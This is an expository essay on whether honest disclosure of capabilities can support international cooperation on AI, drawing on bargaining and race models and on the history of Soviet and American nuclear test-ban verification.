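# Whether truthful disclosure of capabilities enables international cooperation on AI

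## What disclosure must do before rivals can cooperate

Disclosure means telling another party something about one's own capabilities or intentions, in public or in confidence. In arms control it ranges from a minister's speech to a list of missile sites with coordinates. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) it includes what governments say about their military AI programmes and what frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish about their systems. Competing states and companies may all prefer a shared limit, a system of warnings or joint safety work to an unrestrained race, and still fail to agree because they doubt what the others say about themselves. Honest disclosure can solve this problem only if the listener has grounds to believe it, and it can backfire if the listener uses the information for another purpose.

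Capabilities and intentions call for different evidence. A capability is what a weapon, an AI system or a programme can do, and outsiders can often check it by counting missiles, weighing uranium or testing a model. An intention is what the owner plans to do, which no instrument can measure. In practice, capability limits which intentions a state can act on. A state that has dismantled its only enrichment plant, for example, cannot build a bomb this year, whatever its leaders want. But a true statement about capability may leave a rival's doubts about intention unchanged, or make them worse.

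Many agreements require a formal declaration of holdings or activities and provide for verification, which means checking the declaration by inspection, measurement or independent observation. Inspectors judge a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. Suppose a state declares 40 missiles at two bases and inspectors count 40. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state has six more in a tunnel elsewhere. Recounting the missiles at the two bases would not reveal those six, so inspectors can check completeness only by looking in places the state never mentioned. States can do some of this without permission, by watching one another from outside with satellites, seismic sensors and similar tools, which arms-control treaties call national technical means.

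### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Wars and arms races both destroy value, so two rivals who could foresee the outcome would do better to agree to it in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with $100 that two states must divide. If fighting costs each state $20 and both expect an even chance of winning all of the money, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 leaves them better off than war. If each is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

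Fearon argues that rational leaders reach such incompatible estimates because each side has private information about its own forces and willingness to fight. Sharing that information would bring the estimates together and reveal a deal, but each side also wants better terms for itself, and this keeps them from sharing it. A weak state gains by looking strong, since its rival may then concede more, while a strong state may gain by hiding its strength if revealing it would let the rival prepare. AI programmes could face the same incentives, since a laggard has reason to overstate its progress and a leader has reason to keep quiet about its own so as not to spur the others on.

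A true statement can fail to persuade when a bluffer would say the same thing, as happened in the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not stand by if Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia or took military action against it. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

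In early 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Telling the Russians might have won concessions and avoided the war. Yet, as Fearon points out, the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon admits that theorists had not worked out the logic of concealment as fully as the logic of bluffing, so the case illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

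Private information is one of Fearon's two main obstacles, and commitment is the other. Two states may understand each other perfectly and still have no way to bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later want to break. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both obstacles to AI and describes commitment as the bigger danger. If that is right, disclosure addresses the smaller problem, unless it can also make promises easier to keep.

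### A game of restraint

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their programme or to race. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B restrains itself. A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so restraint is at least as good when p ≥ 2/3. B faces the same calculation. Each state therefore has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will restrain itself, and truthful disclosure by one side is not enough if the other stays opaque.

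Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from restraint for every possible value of p. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Since no change in belief makes restraint worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, disclosure can lead to cooperation only in the trust dilemma.

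Much of the argument over AI competition is therefore about which game the players are in. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant the usual premise of those who favour racing, that such a system would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make winning nearly as bad as losing. The rival might attack before the work is finished, the winner might lose control of the system, and whoever ran it could overturn the winning state's constitution. On this argument, racing while the rival holds back is worth less than shared restraint, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

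They add that the threshold falls as the payoff from mutual restraint rises further above the payoff from a mutual race, so verification need not be perfect. In the table above, if mutual restraint paid 10 instead of 4, A would need only 2/9 (about 22%) confidence that B will restrain itself. But this assumes that the payoff from racing alone stays at 3. If that also rises, to 9, the threshold returns to 2/3. The threshold therefore depends on how restraint compares with racing for a state whose rival keeps its word. That comparison depends on whether leaders really believe that winning the race would endanger them too.

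An example in the same paper suggests how demanding the threshold could be. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They therefore build. If they care only about survival, they will hold back only once they think the chance of China building one is below 10%, so disclosure would have to raise their confidence in Chinese restraint from 80% to more than 90%.

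### How a disclosure moves belief

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be any of 200 possible rivals, 100 restrainers and 100 racers. All 100 restrainers would promise to restrain, and so would all 100 racers, because a racer gains when the other side holds back (3 instead of 2 in the trust dilemma, 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma). Hearing B's promise therefore leaves A's estimate of the chance that B is a restrainer at 50%, below the threshold of 2/3.

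Then B admits inspectors. Suppose restrainers pass the inspection 95% of the time, and racers pass 30% of the time because they sometimes hide their racing successfully. Of the 200 rivals, 95 restrainers and 30 racers pass. A rival that passes therefore has a 76% chance (95 out of 125) of being a restrainer, which is high enough for A to restrain.

The result depends on the ratio between the two pass rates and on A's initial belief. If that belief is 25%, the same inspection raises it only to 51%. A second inspection would raise it to 77% if the two were independent, but a racer who has found one good hiding place will pass both. Inspection is also a risk for an honest state, because five in a hundred restrainers fail, and A, seeing a failure, would put the chance that it is facing a restrainer at about 7%.

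Economists call a promise cheap talk when it is as easy to make falsely as truthfully. In Fearon's formal model, a state announces which interests it would fight for before its rival decides how much to grab. If the announcement changes nobody's payoffs, a rival that does not choose at random grabs the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. There are exceptions, such as when the same parties meet so often in similar circumstances that a reputation for honesty is worth keeping.

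A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that would hurt a liar more than an honest state. Fearon's examples, such as mobilising troops or staking a government's standing at home on a threat, show resolve but can also raise the risk of war. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, instead asked how a state could show that it is harmless. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

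Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate their model with simple numbers. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a trusting rival. For a hostile state these are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if the other exploits it, and both get 0 if neither cooperates. They play twice, and the first round can carry smaller stakes than the second. Suppose each side puts only a 25% chance on the other being benign. In a single round, a benign state would cooperate only if that chance were at least 50%. Over two rounds, if the first carries between half and all of the second's stakes, a benign state does best to cooperate immediately and a hostile one does best to exploit its rival immediately. With smaller first-round stakes, hostile states also cooperate in the first round and exploit their rival in the second. With larger ones, cooperating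 is too risky for benign states. If each side puts only a 10% chance on the other being benign, the range narrows to between 20% and 25% of the second round's stakes.

This result is encouraging because it implies that distrust never rules out reassurance altogether. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, benign players cooperated most easily with each other at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated much less than it implies, and players who began with little trust had more difficulty than expected. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but a rival may still discount even a disclosure that ought to convince it.

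A disclosure about capability can work as a signal of this kind when only a state that intends to show restraint can make it without much harm to itself. Giving a rival the location of every large data centre does little harm, in this respect, to a state that plans no secret training run (the computation that produces an AI model), but a good deal to a state that does plan one.

### When silence counts as bad news

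The speakers discussed so far had to be persuaded to offer proof, but in some markets sellers disclose everything without persuasion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. The buyer can infer that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six, because a seller with seven could have got a higher price by saying "at least seven", and that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since sceptical buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's words, the seller does best to state the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it.

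Several of the assumptions behind this argument fail between states. If they held, other states would treat a state's silence about its AI programme as an admission that it was not holding back, and states that were holding back would rush to allow inspections.

One condition is that everyone knows which facts would be bad news. A buyer always prefers more apples, but a state that is silent about its AI capabilities may be hiding either a lead or a weakness. By Fearon's argument it has a motive to hide either, so its rival does not know what "the worst" is. Another condition is that the buyer can use the apple count only to decide what to pay. A military rival can use what it learns to aim weapons, copy methods or redouble its own efforts, so even honest states keep secrets. If, say, 40% of restrainers and all racers stay silent, silence lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that a state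 is a restrainer from 50% to 29%, which is bad news but far from proof that the state is racing.

Lying is also easier for states than for the seller in Grossman's model. The seller can issue a warranty on a diamond's weight, and an objective third party can weigh the diamond and order a refund if the claim was false. A state that has restrained its programme because of a rival's false declaration cannot recover the lost years, and often no court can make the rival compensate it.

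Disclosure must also be complete. Milgrom notes that the result needs a buyer who can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know," which inspectors can rarely do. Milgrom also shows that when the buyer can take in only a few of many observations, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. This resembles a developer choosing which test results to publish. The speaker may also not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* treats a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Such a seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers can no longer read silence as an admission. The same problem applies to developers, who do not always know what their own models can do.

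### Enough access, but not too much

In a prisoner's dilemma, being sure that the other side will hold back is not enough to make restraint worthwhile. Monitoring that continues after the agreement sometimes is, because it lowers the expected payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is again 5, but half the time B detects A's racing early enough to race as well, A gets 3.5 on average (half of 5 plus half of 2) and B gets 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worthwhile once each side is two-thirds sure that the other will hold back, as in the trust dilemma.

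In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom use inspections to escape arms races because access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses (the transparency-security tradeoff). They reject the common explanation that states fear secret cheating, since a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

In their model one state might arm and the other might monitor it. A deal without inspections holds if

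δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Success brings a gain of G over what the cheat would get if caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side represents what cheating puts at risk, which is S, the value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. The cheat loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which happens with probability τ. If each period's dispute is worth 1, δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, S is 0.5 and G is 5, the deal requires τ to be at least about 75%. If λ is halved and the other values stay the same, 24% is enough. The required probability of detection is higher when a rival can arm faster or would gain more from arming.

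If national technical means and spies reach that level alone, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If not, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or volunteering reports. If such openness only raised τ, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation.

But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn where its fuel tanks are. Even voluntary reports may let readers infer things that the reporting state left out. As access grows, the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race improve, until it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough access to detect violations, but not so much that it endangers the monitored state. Suppose the monitoring state needs enough access to detect 75% of violations. If the monitored state can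 safely allow enough for 90% detection, any level of access between the two will support a deal. If it can safely allow only enough for 50%, no level will. Fearon's two obstacles combine in this case, because the monitoring state cannot commit itself not to use what it learns, so the other state refuses access and the doubt about whether it is arming remains.

The gap between floor and ceiling depends on the weapon and on the state. Small, quick or civilian-looking activities need more intrusive inspection. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, involves a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs could involve any number of military bases, since the work is quick and can pass for conventional explosives testing. A closed government with sites inside army compounds also has far more to lose from inspection than a state with a free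 press and civilian-owned sites, where inspectors learn little that was not already public. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. The monitor in their model sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm, a simplification that matters to honest states.

Katzke and Futerman expect the tradeoff to be severe for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is likely to spread through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about a superintelligence project. It would need enormous data centres, which national technical means can already observe, and a state could keep the chips that train the system separate from those that serve its armed forces, so that inspecting the training chips would reveal little about the military ones. They concede that this could change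 if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites or to use much less computation. Satellite images can also show only that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, so the owner would still have to disclose what the chips inside are computing.

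## Models of technology races and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of an AI race in which rivals can race more recklessly if they know exactly how capable each other's AI programmes are. One might expect such knowledge, shared without giving away any secrets, to make them more careful, since neither would be acting on an exaggerated fear of the other.

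### How knowledge can raise the danger

In the model, each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

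Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If μ is 4, recklessness therefore makes up for little of the difference between a strong team and a weak one, whereas if μ is 0.4 it can outweigh any difference in capability. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They thought total ignorance was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

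| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

In the second row, if the teams know nothing, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so its average gain is 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut corners.

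When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams do not need to take. In equilibrium (where neither team can do better by changing its own choice), each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team wins, so the risk is high only if both teams are weak.

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the gap between them determines how much risk the leader takes. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will accept any risk for a chance of winning. A leader that is 0.2 ahead then has to cut its safety to 0.2, the highest level at which a laggard taking no precautions cannot overtake it.

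Suppose the two capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If they know both, the risk is 80%. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.2, the risk is again 20% if each team knows only its own, but it falls to zero if they know both, since the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. Openness therefore lowers the risk when it reveals a wide gap and raises it when it reveals a narrow one. Averaged over all possible pairs, the increase outweighs the reduction in the second and third rows. Raising μ from 2 to 4 reduces the chance of two weak teams much more than the chance of two close ones, which is why the risk falls to a quarter when teams know only their own capability but only to about half when they know both.

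The last row shows that the result does not always hold. When enmity is lower and recklessness matters more than capability, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such conditions and to keep it secret when capability or enmity is high, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Changing what rivals know may also matter less than changing the level of enmity or the number of teams. With μ at 2 and both capabilities known, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. With μ at 4 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 23% to 45%.

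### Luck and the size of the lead

In this model the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, with two states in place of the teams, and let the weaker side win sometimes. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

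Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

States in this model may be uncertain about their own capability, their rival's, or both, and even a state that knows both cannot be sure who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Whether also knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer depends on m. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness is safer when m is below 6 and secrecy is safer when it is above 6. When luck plays a larger part in an open race between close rivals, both sides have much less to gain from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful.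 When capabilities are secret, most of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and these states respond more slowly to an increase in the role of luck.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could work and of how long it would take to build, and spending rose steeply. If AI follows the same course, disclosing capabilities would be safest early in the race and most dangerous near its end, when governments would probably want disclosure most.

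Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical examples to show how the gap between rivals affects a race. In October 1957, Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead of the United States. The United States hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. By contrast, most states without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are known to be so far behind that starting a race would be futile.

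Their example of a large gap hidden by secrecy is the race to build intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could rather than give up. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible disclosure of Soviet forces might have prevented the race. That is plausible, but disclosure would have meant admitting weakness, which, by Fearon's argument, a weak state tries hardest to avoid.

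The case also fits the theory only loosely. American officials raced when they thought they were far behind, whereas in the model a state that knows it is far behind holds back. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Moscow's failure to prove its claims, but Cold War hostility could explain it just as well. They report that Stafford and colleagues found, in another model, that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, similarly finds that laggards wait if they are weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. So a bitter enemy may not be reassured to learn that it is far behind.

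### Announcing progress to make a rival give up

So far, what rivals know has been treated as fixed, but a real developer chooses what to announce. It may announce progress to persuade a rival to drop out. Suppose a rival must spend 10 to stay in a race for a prize of 100. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the goal is achievable, and if it is, the rival has a 50% chance of reaching it first. Staying in is therefore worth 15 on average, so the rival spends the 10.

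When the leader proves that it has passed a milestone, the rival learns that the goal is achievable but also that the leader is ahead. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If the rival now has a one in five chance of winning, staying in the race is worth 20, and it has more reason to continue than before. If its chance is one in 20, staying in is worth only 5, and it gives up. The same true announcement can therefore encourage a close rival and discourage a distant one.

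*Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies milestones that reveal both facts. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), that paper shows that firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) also examine when news of progress makes a rival abandon its research. An earlier version of their work, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival has not already revealed one and research is costly. If research cost nothing, no news would be bad enough to make a rival quit.

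A race that ends this way has one fewer competitor, which may make it safer, but it ends without any agreement. When the lead is small enough for a rival to overtake, firms have a reason to keep quiet instead, even about a danger that others need to know about. Ding's own model covers this problem.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A company may know what its rival can do but not whether the rival is holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in roughly this position.

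In one model of a technology race, each of two firms advances its technology until it stops for good. Progress by whichever firm is ahead can trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. At that point either firm can safely stop first, because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

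Delay weakens this reasoning, since a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, λ the rate of disaster while anyone is racing, and r the rate at which firms discount the future. When these rates are constant, firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

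rα / (λ − α + β)

With r at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1, all per year, the threshold is 1/15 per year, or an average delay of 15 years, which is very easy to meet. But a λ of 1 implies a 63% chance of disaster in a year of racing, and the example also assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational enough to care.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will keep racing no matter what. With the same numbers, suppose a firm believes there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Even that small chance can affect its choice, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end. If news of a stop takes three years on average to reach the rival, two rational firms can still agree on a date and both stop. If it takes one year, they cannot, and both race until disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worth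 the risk, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Better monitoring does harm in the middle of this range because firms then lose little by waiting. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped would rather keep racing until it knows, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than either less or more transparency. The dates in the example have no predictive value because they depend entirely on the chosen rates.

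*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models a race in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe grows at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond only to their current positions. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and at intermediate risk either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product. For example, safety knowledge might advance at 40% of a firm's top speed, and both firms might agree to keep to that pace. A firm that secretly worked at top speed for six months would then gain a lead equal to about three and a half months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Published tests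 of released models would come too late, so firms would need to disclose what they are running internally.

Ding groups the model in *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026) with those of Fudenberg and Koh and of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Ding describes all three as studies of how much rivals' ability to observe one another affects risk-taking and restraint.

### Disclosure on agreed terms

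A party may be willing to reveal a fact for one purpose but fear what else its rival would do with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2022), propose that the party reveal the fact only if its rival has already committed to using it in an agreed way. Their proposal is for computer agents that can read each other's programs. One agent's program could contain the rule "reveal my private information if the other program will respond to it by cooperating", and the agent would check the other program before revealing anything.

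An example based on Fearon's $100 shows why the order matters. State B would win a war with probability 80%, but state A thinks its own chance is 70%. War costs each side $20, so A expects $50 from fighting and B expects $60, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. B could prove its strength by showing A its defence plans, and A would then expect to gain nothing from fighting. But the plans also reveal a weak point that, if A exploited it, would cut B's chance of winning to 40%. A would then expect $40 from a war and B only $20. A would refuse any split that gave it less than $40, leaving B with at most $60, which is no more than B expects from fighting immediately. B therefore keeps its plans secret and the two go to war.

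Suppose instead that A first binds itself to accept $25 if the plans prove that B is strong, and never to use anything else it learns from them. B can then show the plans and receive $75, while A gets $25 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can produce fully efficient agreements, including where unconditional disclosure cannot.

States would find this difficult to copy. A would have to bind itself before seeing the plans, and B would have to verify that the commitment was real. Others can inspect a program line by line, but a government's promise depends on future leaders, on intelligence services that keep their own files, and on generals who will remember where the weak point is. The monitoring state that Coe and Vaynman describe cannot make this promise.

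Limiting what the other side learns would require less trust. An inspectorate that both states accept could examine the plans and report only whether B is strong, or sealed equipment at a data centre could report only whether a training run exceeded an agreed size. B would still have to trust A to honour its side of the bargain, but A would not learn of any weak point to exploit. Both states would also have to trust the inspectors or the equipment, and B's evidence would have to be hard to fake.

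### Why the models disagree

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its precautions once. Nobody can stop in response to a rival's restraint or punish a rival that speeds up, so information affects only how much risk each side takes in a race that will happen anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can react to what they see, so openness can support restraint between close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could also support restraint between states if they could make agreements and respond to each other over time.

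Restraint also depends on the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms go on earning money after they stop, so each has something to protect, and a greater risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything, and a greater risk of disaster instead widens the range of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy even when they expect to lose by it on average. Verification slows this race during development but makes the final stage less stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find openness more dangerous in highly decisive races, although they start from different assumptions.

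In all these races, the same accident would endanger both sides. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, a firm could avoid the danger by stopping alone. Its rival's progress would then matter to it only commercially, and it would have less need to know whether the rival had stopped. Shared risk gives rivals a common interest in preventing accidents, but it also tempts each to leave precautions to the other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, at an enmity of 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities and were already taking some risk cut their safety effort by a further 45% when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

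None of these results comes from observing how states or AI companies behave. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they chose their historical cases to illustrate a theory they already had. Role-playing exercises offer a different kind of evidence, though it is weak. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Several teams often reached the most powerful systems at the same time, which suggests a close race with more than one winner, although the rules of the game may have encouraged that. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, whereas the models of open capabilities assume that everything rivals know about each other is true.

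## Soviet and American nuclear limits and the exchange of data that could be checked

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have the longest record of rivals telling each other about their weapons. In the early 1960s they could not agree on a handful of inspections a year. In the 2010s they exchanged about 2,000 notices a year on individual missiles, launchers and bombers. By 2026 almost all of these exchanges had stopped. Unlike the race models, this record shows what governments did, but it covers only one pair of states.

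### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets would accept at most three inspections a year on their territory, and the Americans wanted at least seven. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* reported to President Kennedy that the talks had reached "a complete impasse".

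The Americans wanted inspections because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In 1958, experts from both sides accepted only one method of telling them apart, which Richards and Zavales (1996) describe in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every distant station should first record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake should make some stations first record a downward one. But when the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement. Swapping a few wires at a station would also reverse the reading, so Western governments refused to rely on stations run by the suspected state.

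The experts had data from a single underground nuclear test. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (one equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Five months later the Americans reported that new tests indicated the network's limit was closer to 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it.

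The Soviet Union had its own reason to distrust inspections. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it regarded inspecting a country that had not yet disarmed as espionage. In November 1961 it withdrew an earlier offer of three inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The fear was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane the year before, and inspectors crossing the country to reach the site of a tremor might have noticed how few long-range missiles it had.

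By 1962, American scientists expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12, that inspectors choose which events to visit at random, and that a visit always exposes a test. A single secret test would bring the total to 13 events, so inspectors would have a 23% chance of discovering it with three inspections a year and a 54% chance with seven. If the Soviet Union needed four secret tests in the year, the chance of catching at least one would be 61% with three inspections and 93% with seven. Seismologists could estimate the number of events, but they could not determine whether a 61% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev or whether the United States could accept a 39% chance of missing all four tests.

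The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that judging whether another state is cooperating is a political problem. States agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want a treaty and think that workable checks will not cost too much. Instruments have known limits, and politicians decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for verification to be "adequate". In *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, Gallagher (2002) notes that a government may demand strict inspection either to be sure of compliance or to make the talks fail. A government may also accept weak checks because it cares more about having an agreement than about whether the other side keeps it.

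The cavity dispute fits this description. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the method of evasion was real but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and keep it secret.

Wiesner's memorandum also suggests that the gap between three and seven inspections was not purely technical. He noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could have accepted Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and asked for two or three more in those areas alone. That would have deterred cheating about as well as a national quota of five or six, while showing inspectors very little of military value.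 But Wiesner did not know whether Khrushchev wanted a treaty, and Kennedy needed two thirds of a sceptical Senate to approve one.

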